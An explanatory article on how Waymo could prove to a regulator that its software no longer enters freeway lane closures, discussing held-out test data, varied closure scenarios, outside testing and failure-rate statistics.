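To get the November restriction lifted, Waymo has to submit data describing how it has addressed the problems. The rules require the department to lift the restriction once the department is satisfied, but they set no number of miles, closures or permitted failures. The order describes the required proof only in general terms, and the department has not publicly asked for secret tests or a count of clean passes. Both come from research practice and would make the proof much stronger.

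Any fix should pass tests that the old software fails, because passing tests that the old software also passes doesn't show that the fix works. Waymo already uses similar reasoning in its collision tests, where it checks that the scenarios can distinguish a faster-reacting model driver from a slower one. For the freeway fault, it could run the old and new software on the same recordings of closures and publish both results.

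The recordings of the 2026 entries are an obvious place to start, but engineers will have studied them closely, so Waymo should also keep some closures out of development. It should also separate the data by closure. If six of the seven Bay Area recordings went into training and the seventh into the test, the test might include cones the software was trained on.

The tests also need to vary the features that could have caused the failures:

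- The crew leaves out the warning sign, or some cones are missing.
- A truck merges towards the car beside a clearly marked closure.
- Traffic queues in the open lane while the closed lane looks empty.
- The closure begins on a bend, in rain or in the dark.
- Patrol cars hold back traffic without any cones.

Changing one feature at a time would help separate the two faults in the June recall. A car that stays out of a closed lane until a truck merges beside it probably has a planning fault. If the car enters the lane whenever the warning sign is missing, the fault is more likely in recognition. *Fail2Drive* used this kind of paired comparison in simulation, and Waymo could do the same with its real software.

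An outside body could also build closures that Waymo's engineers have never seen. This would address the main weakness of company tests, which is that the company chooses what to test and publish. If the software failed at one closure in nine, a test with 30 different layouts would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing at least one failure. If it failed at one in 900, the chance would be only 3 per cent. Such a test can therefore reveal a bad fix, but passing it would not prove that a fix was very good.

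Waymo's supervised freeway tests could supply the many real closures needed to show a low failure rate, since the specialist behind the wheel can take over before the car reaches the cones. If the test cars passed 40 different closures a night, they would need 75 nights to pass the 3,000 required to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, assuming no failures. Many closures last for several nights, so finding 3,000 different ones would take longer. Waymo would also have to let the test cars approach closures that its taxis would normally avoid, because a month of trouble-free freeway driving on routes chosen to avoid road works would provide almost no evidence about the fault.

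Every takeover near a closure needs an explanation, since a cautious specialist may intervene when the car was about to change lanes anyway. Waymo can simulate what the software would have done next, as it did for the 419 events, and count how often the car would have entered the closure. It should publish the number of takeovers as well as the number of simulated entries, because the simulated number depends on the simulator's accuracy.

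Near-failures can reveal a problem sooner than actual entries into a closed lane do. Suppose a car must start leaving the lane at least four seconds before it reaches the cones, and that it does so ten seconds before them on average, with a standard deviation of two seconds. If the times follow a normal distribution, the car would be too late at about one closure in 740. If the average fell to eight seconds following a software update, it would be too late at about one in 44, and engineers could detect the change within a few dozen closures. Waymo would have to count closures that the car doesn't recognise at all separately, because they don't belong to the same distribution.

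The department could also let the cars back onto freeways in stages, since its powers cover hours, areas and fleet size. Starting in the daytime would put fewer workers at risk, because crews often close freeway lanes at night. But a good daytime record would be weak evidence for allowing the cars back at night, because they would have encountered fewer of these closures.
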